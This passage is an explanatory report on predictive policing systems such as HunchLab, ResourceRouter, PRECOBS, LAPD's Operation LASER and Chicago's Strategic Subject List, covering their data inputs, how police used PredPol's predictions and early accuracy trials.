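PredPol's main competitors in predicting where crime would occur also used crime reports, but several added data from outside the police, such as census figures and maps of bars and bus stops. Systems that scored people relied much more on arrests and on officers' notes on people they had stopped. Outsiders know far more about some of these inputs than others. The company that built HunchLab published a detailed account of its model, while US Border Patrol will not name its data sources.

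### HunchLab

Azavea, a mapping software company in Philadelphia, built HunchLab from an idea its chief executive tried around 1998 while working for the city's police. The early tool compared each day's crime data with past data and warned of sudden local increases. Azavea's *HunchLab* (2014), a promotional guide, describes a new version that forecast crime instead. The first pilot departments were adopting it at the start of 2014. Like PredPol, the new version divided a city into cells of 500 by 500 feet and picked out those with the highest expected crime.

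According to Upturn, police departments using HunchLab had to supply records of crimes and calls for service, each with a category and a location. PredPol's lists of its data did not include calls for service. Azavea, HunchLab's developer, could add the locations of bars, hospitals and bus stops, census figures on vacant homes, the slope of the land, weather and school schedules.

HunchLab learned from these data quite differently from PredPol. It treated each cell in each hour as a separate example, with a record of what was known about the cell at the time and how many crimes followed. For Lincoln, Nebraska, three years of data covered about 12,000 cells and 26,000 hours, or about 312 million examples. From a sample of these, the software built a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as whether the cell had any crime in the past year. It then built a second tree to predict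 the first one's errors, and repeated this step hundreds of times. Each type of crime had its own model, and the police department helped decide how much weight to give each type.

PredPol's published formula has a fixed form, so anyone can see how a burglary report affects a score. HunchLab's software determined which inputs mattered, so an auditor would need the fitted model, not just a list of possible inputs, to find out which ones influenced a forecast.

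Azavea argued that the extra data made forecasts more reliable. If patrols prevent crime in the predicted areas, recorded crime there falls, and a system that uses only crime data may wrongly rate those areas as low-risk. Data showing that a cell contains three bars could help correct this. But extra data do not correct for crimes that police record only because they were there, since the model is still trained to predict recorded crime. If officers spend a lot of time at one bus station and record many minor assaults, the model could rate other bus stations as high-risk and send patrols to them, even where officers have recorded nothing.

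*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) is the best record of the data HunchLab used in practice. It describes a trial of different ways to patrol the areas where HunchLab predicted crime. The inputs included crime levels over periods from 28 to 364 days, and crime in the last 3, 7 and 14 days. They also included median household income, the share of households with no income, median rent, the median age of residents, and the shares of homes that were rented or vacant. The software could also use weather and special events, but the trial did not include them.

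HunchLab's list of variables includes income, but not race or arrests. PredPol's formula has no equivalent to the income variable. HunchLab could give two cells with the same crime history different scores because one was in a poorer neighbourhood. Nobody can now check how often that happened in the trial. Ratcliffe and colleagues explain that the log files showing which variables mattered for each crime type were no longer available after Azavea sold the software.

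Azavea gave conflicting accounts of whether HunchLab used data about people. Its 2014 guide says the model could incorporate the "proximity and concentration of known offenders" and past police presence from GPS records. After Azavea sold HunchLab, its chief executive wrote in *Why We Sold HunchLab* that the company's guidelines ruled out using data on arrests, gang status and criminal backgrounds. Forecasts were to come from "public reports of crime" rather than data produced by police activity.

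The guide may have advertised an option that no customer chose. The chief executive also wrote that no department had ever asked to use arrest data or personal data, and the Philadelphia inputs are consistent with this. They include nothing about offenders, and their only measures of police presence are the number of police stations and how close they were. But Azavea did not explain how it separated crimes reported by the public from crimes found by officers.

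### ResourceRouter

ShotSpotter, now SoundThinking, bought HunchLab in October 2018. It renamed the software Missions, then Connect, then ResourceRouter. SoundThinking planned to move PredPol's customers to this patrol-planning product in 2023.

The models in SoundThinking's ResourceRouter train on past crimes from a police department's records management system. SoundThinking tests them against six months of actual crime before the department starts to use them. The company's *A Citizen’s Guide to ResourceRouter* (2021, updated April 2023) defines predictive policing as a strategy that uses historical data on crimes or offenders to predict where crime may occur. ResourceRouter fits that definition, although the guide presents it as an alternative to predictive policing.

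The guide gives a fuller list of inputs than any PredPol document does. Besides crime reports, ResourceRouter uses data on streets and buildings, hills and waterways, weather, holidays, school and sports schedules, and the locations of schools, hospitals, banks and places that sell alcohol. It also uses gunfire detections from departments that have ShotSpotter's microphones. These detections do not depend on 911 calls, but they exist only where a city has installed the microphones.

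SoundThinking states in the guide that ResourceRouter "does not use arrest, demographic, or personally identifiable data". On the next page, the guide lists census data on "social, economic, housing, and demographic characteristics", with population density and vehicle density as examples. The company may mean that it uses only a few harmless census figures, or that it uses no demographic data about individuals. In either case, it is unclear whether the model includes neighbourhood income, as HunchLab's did in Philadelphia. To find out, an auditor would need the list of census variables for each customer.

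SoundThinking's *ResourceRouter Frequently Asked Questions* lists gunfire, homicide, aggravated assault, robbery, burglary, vehicle theft and other theft as the crimes the company forecasts. Departments can choose among these, but the company says it will not model crimes that are "largely susceptible to enforcement bias". This is stricter, at least on paper, than PredPol's approach, which was to advise customers on which crimes to leave out but let them decide.

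The company's documents are inconsistent about which offences the software excludes. The guide and a fact sheet from SoundThinking (2021) both list vandalism, drug use and traffic stops as excluded. SoundThinking's separate crime modelling policy (2021), however, excludes most lesser offences "except for Simple Assault and Destruction/Damage/Vandalism". There is a case for including vandalism, because property owners often report broken windows. But officers also find graffiti on patrol, and a resident reading the guide would think the software ignored vandalism.

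The policy also excludes domestic violence and shoplifting, on the grounds that patrols do not affect them. It excludes "obvious locations" such as a housing project as well, but SoundThinking does not explain how the software applies this rule. If the software removed such locations from its forecasts, it might have kept a complex like Buena Vista in Elgin off the map.

As with PredPol, the exclusions depend on the type of crime, not on who started the report. This could matter most for assaults, since officers who break up a fight decide whether to record it and how seriously to classify it.

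ResourceRouter is also designed to limit how much time officers spend in one place. When an officer starts a visit, a timer appears on the screen and sends an alert after 15 minutes. SoundThinking chose that length because of research suggesting that visits of 10 to 15 minutes deter the most crime for the time spent. A separate meter shows whether an area has had its "prescribed" number of visits, although the guide does not give the number. The timer gives officers "visual guidance", and nothing in the guide suggests that it prevents them from staying longer. If officers follow them, such limits could weaken a feedback loop by reducing the number of offences that officers find in a predicted area.

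### Risk terrain modelling

Risk terrain modelling is based on the features of a place. Joel Caplan and Les Kennedy of Rutgers University developed it, and the university offered free software that automates it. HunchLab included a version of the method.

An analyst begins with a map of one type of crime and separate maps of features that might attract it, such as bars, schools and foreclosed homes. The software tests whether the crime tends to occur near each feature, or where many of them cluster. It drops the features that do not help, weights the rest, and scores each small area of the city by the features around it. A corner close to a bar and a petrol station can score highly even if it has had no recent crime, whereas PredPol would need crime reports from that cell.

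The method still depends on police records, because past crime determines which features count. The features can also come from police records. *Micro Places*, a summary from the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy (CEBCP) at George Mason University, describes a project on gun violence in Newark, New Jersey. The model found 11 significant risk factors. Ten were features such as restaurants, takeaways, liquor stores, abandoned properties and schools, and the other was narcotics arrests.

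Including drug arrests may have made the Newark forecast more accurate, because drug markets can attract shootings. It also meant that a street's risk depended partly on where police had chosen to make those arrests. An auditor who knew only that the model predicted gun violence from the environment would miss this. Officers, however, responded to the forecast by visiting restaurants, takeaways and petrol stations in the target areas and speaking to the managers, not by focusing on places with drug arrests. Other cities could choose different features, so their risk terrain models may not use the same data as Newark's.

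### PRECOBS

PRECOBS, a commercial product from the German company Institut für musterbasierte Prognosetechnik, had a narrower purpose than its American counterparts. The company developed it to predict "near-repeat" burglaries, which happen soon after an earlier burglary nearby. PredPol also modelled this pattern. Police used PRECOBS in Bavaria, in parts of Switzerland, and in a pilot in Baden-Württemberg that covered Stuttgart and Karlsruhe.

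The software uses police records of home burglaries, including the place, the time, how the burglar got in and what was stolen. It looks for signs of a professional burglar who is likely to strike again nearby, so a break-in by an opportunist, or by someone the victim knows, may not lead to a forecast. In PredPol's formula, every burglary raises the predicted risk of further burglaries by the same amount.

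Victims report most home burglaries, so PRECOBS came closer than most systems to using only victims' reports. Officers still influenced the data when they recorded the method of entry, which they often have to infer from a damaged door or window. PRECOBS also offered no help with crimes that lack a near-repeat pattern.

AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group that tracks automated systems, lists three Swiss cantons that used PRECOBS: Zurich, Aargau and Basel-Landschaft. Basel-Landschaft stopped in 2020 because the software no longer met its requirements for crime analysis. The group names LogObject AG as the developer, so the product seems to have changed owners since the German pilot.

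### Operation LASER in Los Angeles

While the LAPD was using PredPol to forecast property crime, it also ran Operation LASER, which aimed to reduce gun violence. LAPD staff and a research firm, Justice & Security Strategies, designed the program with about $900,000 in federal grants. It began in the Newton division in September 2011 and had spread to 16 of the city's 21 divisions by the time the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General reviewed it in 2019. One part of the program identified places, and the other ranked people the department called "chronic offenders".

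LAPD staff used software from Palantir, a data analysis company, to search many databases at once, including arrests, crime reports, criminal histories and field interview cards, on which officers record whom they have stopped and spoken to. Staff also used Palantir to produce a bulletin on each chosen person, with a photograph, address, vehicles and recent police contacts. Analysts in each division produced the ranking themselves, without a Palantir algorithm. They read arrest reports, investigative reports and field interview cards every day, looking for violence or guns. They then chose people to score and added up points by a simple set of rules.

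Under the original rules, a person received:

- 5 points for being a gang member
- 5 points for being on parole or probation
- 5 points for any prior arrest with a handgun
- 5 points for any violent crime on their criminal record
- 1 point for each "quality police contact" in the last two years

The 12 people with the most points went on the division's list.

As a hypothetical example, a man is on probation, and police have recorded him as a gang member. Officers arrested him with a handgun 18 months ago, but he has no violent crime on his record. He has 15 points. Over the last two years, officers have also stopped him four times and filled in a card each time. If all four stops count as quality police contacts, his total is 19. If officers stop him again next week, it rises to 20, even if they find nothing and let him go. That point could move him into the top 12. Officers at roll call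 would then see his bulletin and might look for him, which could lead to more stops and more points.

How easily this could happen depends on what "quality" meant, which the LAPD's written materials did not define. Staff told the inspector general that it referred to field interview cards describing an incident that involved a gun. If only one of the man's four stops involved a gun, his total before the next stop would be 16. Under that reading, a stop that didn't involve a gun would not raise his score, but an analyst could have counted it without breaking the written rules.

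In 2017, the LAPD changed two of the rules. It began to give 5 points for each arrest for violent crime in the last two years, and 5 for each incident in that period in which the person used a gun. Two recent arrests for assault would now add 10 points to the invented man's score, compared with 5 before. The documents contained no instructions for arrests that prosecutors rejected or that led to no conviction. It was also unclear whether possessing a gun counted as using one, so his handgun arrest might have been worth 5 points or none.

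### What the inspector general found

In practice, police chose many people for the list without using points. The inspector general's staff visited eight divisions and found that five chose people through informal referrals from officers. Three of those five calculated the points afterwards so that they could enter the person in the database. Two of the eight divisions did not use points, and three of the eight included people whose only arrests were for property crime.

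The database listed 637 people when the LAPD suspended it in August 2018. Of these, 112 had zero points, and the highest score was 101. A breakdown existed for only 255 people. Among them, 44 percent had at most one arrest for violent crime and about half had no arrests for gun crime, although the programme was meant to find violent repeat offenders. Nearly 10 percent had no quality police contacts, while several people had between 20 and 45. Under the original rules, that many contacts could add more points than all the other items combined.

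The inspector general also looked up the race of everyone marked as active in the database. About 53 percent were Latino, 31 percent Black and 15 percent white. This was close to the make-up of people arrested for serious violent crime in the city from 2012 to 2018, who were 49 percent Latino, 34 percent Black and 12 percent white. The comparison suggests that the selection added little racial disparity to that already present in arrests. It cannot show whether the arrests were fair, because both sets of figures came from police decisions.

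Most people on the list seem to have had little direct contact with police because they were on it, though the records are poor. Almost 30 percent of people in the database had no updates. When officers tried to make contact or check whether someone was obeying the terms of parole or probation, they failed to find the person about 70 percent of the time. Arrests accounted for about a third of the 2,250 updates and stops for another 14 percent, but the inspector general usually could not tell whether LASER had prompted them. One division instructed officers in its bulletins to stop the person shown or to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so", although the approved wording included a warning that a bulletin did not justify a stop.

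For the place-based part of LASER, analysts used mapping software to plot violent and gun-related crimes, then drew a box around the densest cluster. Each zone stayed in place for at least nine months, whereas PredPol recalculated its boxes every day. Officers also used their own experience to choose "anchor points", addresses they believed were connected to the crime in a zone.

GPS records showed 138,498 hours of police time in the LASER zones in 2018, but 51 percent of it came from vehicles that were not in service. Three zones contained a police facility, so cars parked there counted as patrols. After removing the out-of-service time, the inspector general found an average of 4.6 hours per zone per day, including about 30 minutes of stops, extra patrol and other activity that officers started themselves. Violent crime fell by 5 percent in the zones and by 4 percent elsewhere in the same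 divisions, but the inspector general advised against drawing strong conclusions from such figures. The LAPD ended LASER in 2019.

### The Chicago and Pasco lists

The Chicago Police Department developed its Strategic Subject List with researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology, using federal money. An early version, from 2013, was based on whom police had arrested together. A person ranked higher if people arrested with them, or people arrested with those people, had later been murdered.

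A later version gave each person a risk score from 0 to 500. The city published a copy without names that covered almost 400,000 people, and listed the eight inputs:

- the number of times the person had been shot
- the number of times they had been a victim of aggravated battery or assault
- their age at their latest arrest
- prior arrests for violent offences
- prior arrests for drug offences
- prior arrests for unlawful use of a weapon
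- gang affiliation
- the trend in their recent criminal activity

The two inputs about victims came from crimes committed against the person being scored. Most of the rest depended on arrests or on police deciding that they belonged to a gang. Two people who used drugs equally often could therefore have received different scores if officers had searched only one of them. Chicago stopped using the list in 2019.

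The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, also devised its own system. The *Tampa Bay Times* obtained the office's manual and described the scoring in 2020. People gained points for each arrest, even if prosecutors later dropped the charges, and for being a suspect. According to the manual, scores would also increase if someone missed a court date, broke the terms of probation or appeared in at least five police reports, but it didn't give the amount. Analysts then used their judgement to choose the final list from the highest scorers.

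Under Pasco's rules, the five reports could include ones that named the person as a witness or a victim. The same record can mean different things depending on a system's purpose. If a woman reported five burglaries at her address, a place-based system would raise the predicted risk there, while Pasco's system could have raised her own score as a likely offender.

The office kept a separate list of schoolchildren it considered at risk of becoming criminals, based on school grades, attendance and records of childhood abuse or neglect. Schools and welfare agencies had created these records for different purposes, and a child could be listed without ever having been arrested.

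### Border Patrol and financial records

US Border Patrol uses data even further removed from crime records. In *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*, published by the news outlet 404 Media in September 2026, Cox (2026) reported that the agency's Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams analyse financial activity and other data, then pass names to local police. The police can then stop people whom nobody suspects of a specific crime. Cox identified one team in Spokane, Washington, and another in Laredo, Texas.

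The main evidence is a document from one criminal case. In it, a Border Patrol agent, Matthew Phelps, explained why he had flagged a driver, Kyle William Olson. Phelps had seen "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity" and had looked at Olson's arrests and criminal history, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*, which draws on 404 Media's report. In May, a Montana Highway Patrol sergeant had stopped Olson on Interstate 90 and told him that something was partly covering his number plate. Police charged Olson with driving under the influence, and later with possessing marijuana with intent to distribute. Prosecutors then had to share the document with the defence.

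The agency would not tell 404 Media what financial activity it monitors or whether it obtains warrants. *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, an October 2026 analysis by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, adds legal concerns but also relies on 404 Media for the facts. Tau and Burke (2025) separately reported for the Associated Press, in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, that Border Patrol monitors millions of drivers with cameras that read number plates. 404 Media describes this monitoring as part of the same programme.

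The units call their work "predictive", but it is not publicly known whether a statistical model flagged Olson or Phelps judged his records suspicious without one. The marijuana in Olson's car does not show that the method is accurate. The document became public because police charged him. If police had stopped, searched and released a driver, there would have been no court case, and the driver would probably have had no way to learn that financial records had prompted the stop.

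### Which records each system uses

In this table, "not listed" means the known inputs do not include that type of record, and "not disclosed" means the operator or vendor has not made the answer public.

| System | Crime reports | Calls for service | Arrest records | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PredPol | Yes | Shots-fired calls, for one known customer | Not listed | None known |
| HunchLab | Yes | Yes | No, according to the company | Census data including income, land use, bars, transport |
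| ResourceRouter | Yes, for chosen crime types | Not disclosed | No, according to the company | Gunfire sensors, weather, places, census data (full list of variables not disclosed) |
| Risk terrain model, Newark | Yes, for gun violence | Not listed | Yes, for drugs | Businesses, schools, foreclosures, abandoned properties |
| PRECOBS | Yes, for home burglary | Not listed | Not listed | Method of entry and goods stolen, from the burglary records |
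| Operation LASER, people | Yes, read by analysts | Not listed | Yes | Field interview cards, gang membership, parole or probation |
| Chicago's Strategic Subject List | Yes, for victims of shootings and assaults | Not listed | Yes | Gang affiliation, age at latest arrest |
| Pasco sheriff's lists | Yes, including as a suspect, witness or victim | Not listed | Yes | Missed court dates, probation violations; for children, school and welfare records |
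| Border Patrol teams | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes, in the one documented case | Financial activity (source not disclosed), number-plate readers |

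## How did police departments use the predictions?

Police departments differed widely in how they used PredPol's boxes. Los Angeles officers drove into them hundreds of times a day, usually for less than a minute. Other departments paid for predictions that had little or no influence on where their officers went. The predictions could prevent crimes or lead to stops only if officers went to the boxes.

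### The intended routine

PredPol advised officers to "get in the box" in their free time, according to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021). Officials in some cities told the reporters that officers often drove to a box and did their paperwork there. This was consistent with PredPol's claim that police presence alone would discourage crime.

PredPol produced a set of boxes for each 12-hour period. When LAPD officers were not busy with a radio call or other duties, they received a "mission" to go to one of the boxes and be visible there.

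PredPol called the time officers spent in a box "dosage". The LAPD recorded it in three ways, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General. PredPol's software calculated it from the GPS device in each police car. Palantir's software combined the GPS data with status codes that officers entered. Officers could also report to the dispatch system when they reached and left a box. Before its cars had GPS devices, the LAPD relied on these reports alone, and an officer who forgot to report leaving would seem to have stayed much longer.

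### Patrols in Los Angeles

To see what officers did in practice, the inspector general's office downloaded PredPol's GPS records for January 2019. The records covered 24,247 visits to about 1,359 boxes, totaling about 1,293 hours.

| Length of visit | Visits | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds or less | 13,645 | 56% |
| 31 seconds to 1 minute | 4,206 | 17% |
| 1 to 5 minutes | 4,419 | 18% |
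| 5 to 10 minutes | 656 | 3% |
| 10 minutes to 1 hour | 1,126 | 5% |
| More than 1 hour | 195 | 1% |

About 74 percent of visits lasted a minute or less. The inspector general thought that on most visits officers were probably just driving through or past a box, and could not tell whether they had gone there on purpose.

The total of 1,293 hours is a poor guide to the length of a typical visit, because at least 630 of those hours, nearly half, came from the 5 percent of visits that lasted longer than ten minutes. The other visits would add up to only about 660 hours even if each had lasted the maximum time for its row in the table.

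These long visits are also the hardest to interpret. The two boxes where officers spent the most time, with 458 and 189 visits, both contained LAPD facilities. Together they accounted for 30 percent of all visits longer than an hour, so the software may have counted cars parked at a police building as patrols. Five visits were recorded as lasting more than ten hours. The inspector general's staff checked the officers' activity logs and found that they had been answering calls and doing other work in the surrounding area. The staff considered a GPS fault or a mix-up between units but could not find the cause.

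Officers also seem to have skipped many boxes. The Markup counted an average of just over a thousand predictions a day for Los Angeles, while the January records show about 780 visits a day. If January was typical, officers did not visit at least a fifth of the predicted boxes. The share was probably much higher, because officers visited some boxes repeatedly. Eight locations had more than 200 visits each during the month, while over a third of locations had three or fewer. Some of the rarely visited locations may have been predicted on only a few days.

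### Two systems that disagreed

The LAPD mainly used Palantir's figures to track dosage, the time officers spent in the predicted boxes, but these often differed greatly from PredPol's. The inspector general found that Palantir had recorded 3,877 hours of dosage in the Devonshire division in a year, while PredPol had recorded 901. In the Harbor division, Palantir had recorded 9 hours and PredPol 373. Devonshire officers spent about 430 times as long in the boxes as Harbor officers according to Palantir's figures, but about 2.4 times as long according to PredPol's.

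The inspector general thought the status codes were the likely reason. Palantir relied on officers to enter a code when they reached a box and close it when they left. It would have missed most visits in Harbor if officers there rarely entered the code, and counted hours spent elsewhere in Devonshire if officers there often forgot to close it. PredPol's automatic records avoided this problem but included the police buildings and the unexplained ten-hour visits, so neither system gives a reliable total.

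This makes it hard to say whether the patrols reduced crime. Palantir recorded 28,264 hours in the boxes across the city in 2018, up 41 percent from 2017, while reported vehicle crime fell by 3 percent. But the recorded hours may have risen because officers became better at entering the code, or worse at closing it. Even if patrols increased, vehicle crime could have fallen for other reasons. A proper test would compare places where officers spent more time with places where they spent less, but the two systems disagreed about which places those were, so the inspector general abandoned plans to break the figures down by division or by quarter.

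Officers logged 918 hours under the PredPol code inside Operation LASER zones in 2018, so the two programmes sometimes sent police to the same streets. This made it hard to attribute a fall in crime there to one programme or the other.

The records are also poor for measuring harm. The inspector general concluded that PredPol's effect on residents seemed limited, because most visits were very short and most locations had only a few a month. This is reasonable for a typical visit, since an officer who drives through a box in 20 seconds has not stopped anyone there. The conclusion is weaker for the 1,321 visits that lasted longer than ten minutes. Some may have been stops or responses to radio calls, but the records did not link visits to what officers did. The inspector general recommended collecting data that would make this link.

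The Markup reports that an LAPD officer stopped Corey Moses, a Black man, on 11 February 2019 for smoking in a no-smoking area by a train station, at a time and place covered by a PredPol prediction. The officer ran his name, found a warrant for an unpaid fare-evasion fine and arrested him, and Moses spent the night in jail. The LAPD did not respond when asked whether the prediction had brought the officer there, so it is unclear whether software that the department used to predict vehicle crime led to an arrest over a train fare.

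Jamie Garcia, an organiser with the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, criticised the inspector general's whole review for leaving out the people affected by the LAPD's data-driven programmes. She told MuckRock that the review did not mention the programmes' effects on human and civil rights (*Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*). Her criticism is fair about PredPol, because the inspector general's office measured how long police cars spent in the boxes but did not examine what happened to people in those boxes.

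### Departments that bought predictions but did not follow them

Plainfield provides the only other substantial dosage records. It paid $20,500 for its first year of PredPol and $15,500 for a one-year extension. Police recorded visits to only 129 of the 23,760 boxes that PredPol marked there in 2018, or about half a percent, according to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023). Plainfield officials told the reporters, who had first assumed that such sparse data must be incomplete, that the department had never used the software to direct patrols and that any overlap between a patrol and a box was a coincidence.

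The police said dispatchers logged these visits from officers' radio calls, but The Markup's news story describes an "automated monitoring system" that tagged police cars. The dispatchers' logs seem the more likely source, because the recorded visits averaged about 20 minutes, whereas GPS in Los Angeles recorded thousands that lasted only seconds. With about 80 boxes a day in a small city, GPS would probably also have recorded many more passing cars. Plainfield officers may therefore have driven through more boxes than the records show, though not necessarily because they were following the predictions.

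A statement quoted on PredPol's website contradicts the officials. Plainfield sergeant Larry Brown wrote, "I train our 100+ officers on how to patrol PredPol boxes", and described a robbery ten feet from a prediction. Captain David Guarino told The Markup that he did not know of the incident or how Brown had reached that conclusion, and the reporters could not reach Brown, who retired in 2018. Brown may well have trained officers who then ignored the boxes, or he may have been describing an earlier period. For most of 2018, the visit records support Guarino.

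In West Springfield, Massachusetts, the police never shared the predictions with individual officers. Sergeant Joseph LaFrance told The Markup that the department did not renew its contract because it did not need to pay for a system "to tell us what we already knew", for example that a shopping plaza had a shoplifting problem. The sheriff's office in Boone County, Indiana, used PredPol to get a general sense of where crime was happening. It did not use the software for daily patrols but said it might start. Alexandria, Louisiana, and Temple Terrace, Florida, were the two customers still paying in 2021 for software they no longer used.

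The number of predictions is a poor guide to the amount of policing. In Jacksonville, Texas, PredPol predicted assaults at the Sweet Union Apartments, a public housing complex, 3,276 times in 614 days, or about five times a day. Some predictions were repeats, which the company attributed to the department's surplus shifts. Five predictions in a day might therefore have led to five visits, one or none. The police did not respond to questions about this, and The Markup could not establish whether patrols there had increased.

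Police can also spend a lot of time in a prediction box for reasons unrelated to the prediction. PredPol made 2,900 predictions in 29 months for the Buena Vista housing complex in Elgin, Illinois. Deputy chief Adam Schuessler told The Markup that officers were often there because of a couple of police programmes focused on the complex.

Sergeant John Bender of the Decatur, Georgia, police told The Markup that his department liked PredPol and that, together with officers' own knowledge, it helped them use patrols "more efficiently and effectively". Decatur and Boone County were the only two active users among the 13 agencies that replied to the reporters. Another 25 agencies did not reply, and some of them may also have been satisfied with the software. Bender gave no figures, including on how often officers went to the predicted boxes.

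Several former customers were much less positive about the software. Piscataway's police chief, Thomas Mosier, called it "clunky". Lieutenant Greg Mack of Milpitas, California, wrote in a 2014 evaluation, a year after his department signed up, that it was "time consuming and impractical".

Some clients were private security firms rather than police departments. The Markup did not investigate how these firms used their predictions, or how clients used the forecasts of oil theft in Venezuela and protests in Bahrain. Forecasting protests seems inconsistent with PredPol's advice to predict crimes with clear victims, since a protest may have no victim and may not be a crime.

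### How Los Angeles dropped PredPol

The LAPD signed a contract with PredPol in 2011 and first used the software in the Foothill division. By 2019 it was available throughout the city, free of charge to the department. The inspector general published a review in March 2019.

In April, Chief Michel Moore told the police commission, the civilian board that oversees the LAPD, that the department would stop using its list of chronic offenders but keep PredPol while it reworked the programme. He said losing PredPol would "disadvantage" officers. Commissioner Dale Bonner asked why the department could not suspend PredPol in the meantime and compared Moore's approach to "working on your car as it drives down the highway", according to Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*.

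In October 2019, the LAPD announced changes, which the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD changing controversial program that uses data* describes. The department would:

- create a unit to oversee its data-driven strategies
- publish periodic reports on the programmes and their results
- ask community groups for their views before starting new ones
- finish a manual within weeks
- stop having officers log the time they spent in PredPol's boxes

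Ending the manual logs would remove one source of error. But the inspector general had asked for better dosage data, and the department did not explain in its announcement what would replace the logs. Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition accused the department of "sanitizing" the programme by scaling it back and dropping words like "dosage". Moore rejected the claim that PredPol unfairly targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. The commission cleared the public from the room, then accepted the changes by three votes to none.

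Commissioner Sandra Figueroa-Villa did not take part. The newspaper had reported in August that her nonprofit accepted $7,500 from PredPol in 2014, when the company was trying to expand within the LAPD. She said she had taken the money at the mayor's request.

The manual still had not appeared five months later, when the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition (2020) wrote to the commissioners on 9 March 2020 about the "continuing use" of PredPol and the manual's "impending release". On 15 April, the LAPD stopped using PredPol. A memo quoted by BuzzFeed News attributed the decision to the city's financial crisis and the pandemic, which had led to a freeze on new contracts. Moore called it "a hard decision" and cited projected costs of "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020).

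Khan told BuzzFeed News that the programme ended because of organising, not the pandemic. The coalition had campaigned against PredPol for years, and about 450 academics had signed a letter rejecting the thinking behind it.

Both explanations are plausible. The freeze explains the timing well, particularly if the LAPD was about to start paying for software it had been getting free, though the memo as quoted does not mention this. But the department still had to choose what to cut. After nine years, it could not show that PredPol reduced crime, and the campaign had made the programme harder to defend in public, which probably made it easier to cut.

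The LAPD announced a framework called Data-Driven Community-Focused policing in the same month that it ended its PredPol program, according to the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Organizing against and exposing LAPD's use of data to criminalize communities*.

By the end of September 2020, 20 of the 38 agencies The Markup examined had stopped using PredPol, 11 of them that year, according to the dates of use it confirmed. In June 2020, Santa Cruz, California, a PredPol customer, became the first US city to ban predictive policing, the Los Angeles Times reported.

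### Who uses place-based prediction in 2026?

American police can still buy place-based predictions, but it is unclear how many departments use them. The best-documented product is ResourceRouter, which SoundThinking still listed in its results for 2025. The company claimed "more than 300 customers", but that total includes customers for its ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, its police search engine and its software for managing investigations. SoundThinking also reported that ShotSpotter went live in ten new cities in 2025, but a city can install the microphones without buying patrol forecasts.

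Departments can pay for patrol software without using its predictions, so a list of ResourceRouter contracts would not show how many departments use them. Alexandria and Temple Terrace did this with PredPol, and San Ramon, California, chose a version without predictions. A reliable count would include only departments that bought the predictions and whose officers received them.

In 2021, Andrew Ferguson told The Markup that crime prediction was becoming one feature among many in the data systems that large technology companies sell to police. He expected those companies to keep offering it, but said "they're just not going to call it predictive policing". When The Markup contacted Microsoft, Accenture and ShotSpotter, all three distanced themselves from the term, although each had previously pitched or publicised its products for predictive policing. A search of city contracts for "predictive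 policing" could miss many of the systems in use.

The number of police departments using PredPol was uncertain even when it was one of the best-known products on the market. MuckRock put it at about 50 in March 2019. The Markup's count of 38 agencies is better documented, but PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said it was not an accurate count of the company's clients since 2018 and declined to give the real number.

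## How accurate were the predictions, and did they reduce crime?

In trials run by its founders, PredPol's algorithm predicted more crimes than police analysts did, but it missed at least nine in ten. It is much less clear that its predictions reduced crime, or reduced it more than ordinary patrols of known trouble spots would have. Tests of other systems in Philadelphia and Shreveport, Louisiana, did not settle the question.

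### Algorithm against analyst

Because patrols may prevent the crimes a forecast predicts, Mohler and colleagues measured accuracy with "silent" tests, in which officers did not see the predictions being scored. In Kent, the algorithm and a crime analyst each marked 20 boxes per 12-hour shift in two police divisions on 58 days in early 2013, and no officer received either set. In the Southwest Division of Los Angeles, officers received either the algorithm's map or the analyst's, chosen at random each day, so the researchers scored each method on the 117 days when officers had the other method's map.

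| Division | Crimes in the algorithm's boxes | Crimes in the analyst's boxes | Share of area in boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 60 of 615 (9.8%) | 42 of 615 (6.8%) | 0.11% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 39 of 576 (6.8%) | 23 of 576 (4.0%) | 0.12% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 46 of 986 (4.7%) | 20 of 933 (2.1%) | 1.32% |

The algorithm predicted between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. Its advantage is less certain in the two Kent divisions than in Southwest. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which gave p-values of 0.03 in Maidstone and 0.04 in Sevenoaks. The more usual two-tailed test would double these to about 0.06 and 0.08, both above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

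The algorithm also saved work. The Kent analyst spent three to four hours a day on the boxes, mostly studying where known prolific offenders lived and spent time. The Los Angeles analysts spent up to two hours and tended to put boxes on clusters of recent crimes.

That habit made the Los Angeles analysts fairly easy to beat. In Southwest, a map of the cells with the most crime in the previous seven days would have captured 2.9 percent of crimes, slightly more than the analyst did, though the difference could be due to chance. The algorithm used 365 days of crime reports. Mohler and colleagues cite earlier studies in which statistical models beat simpler maps on historical data, but they do not report how a plain count of crimes over the same 365 days would have performed in these tests. Such a count might have done nearly as well as the algorithm, because the algorithm's boxes barely moved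 from day to day. The tests therefore show that the algorithm beat methods based on recent crimes and known offenders, but they do not show that its aftershock formula was the reason.

### 510 days of patrols in Los Angeles

In the field trials, officers in three LAPD divisions (Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest) patrolled the boxes. Each day, the researchers randomly chose whether a division got the algorithm's map or the analyst's. The maps looked the same, and neither officers nor commanders knew there were two kinds. Between November 2011 and January 2013, the trials covered 249 days with the algorithm's boxes and 261 with the analysts'.

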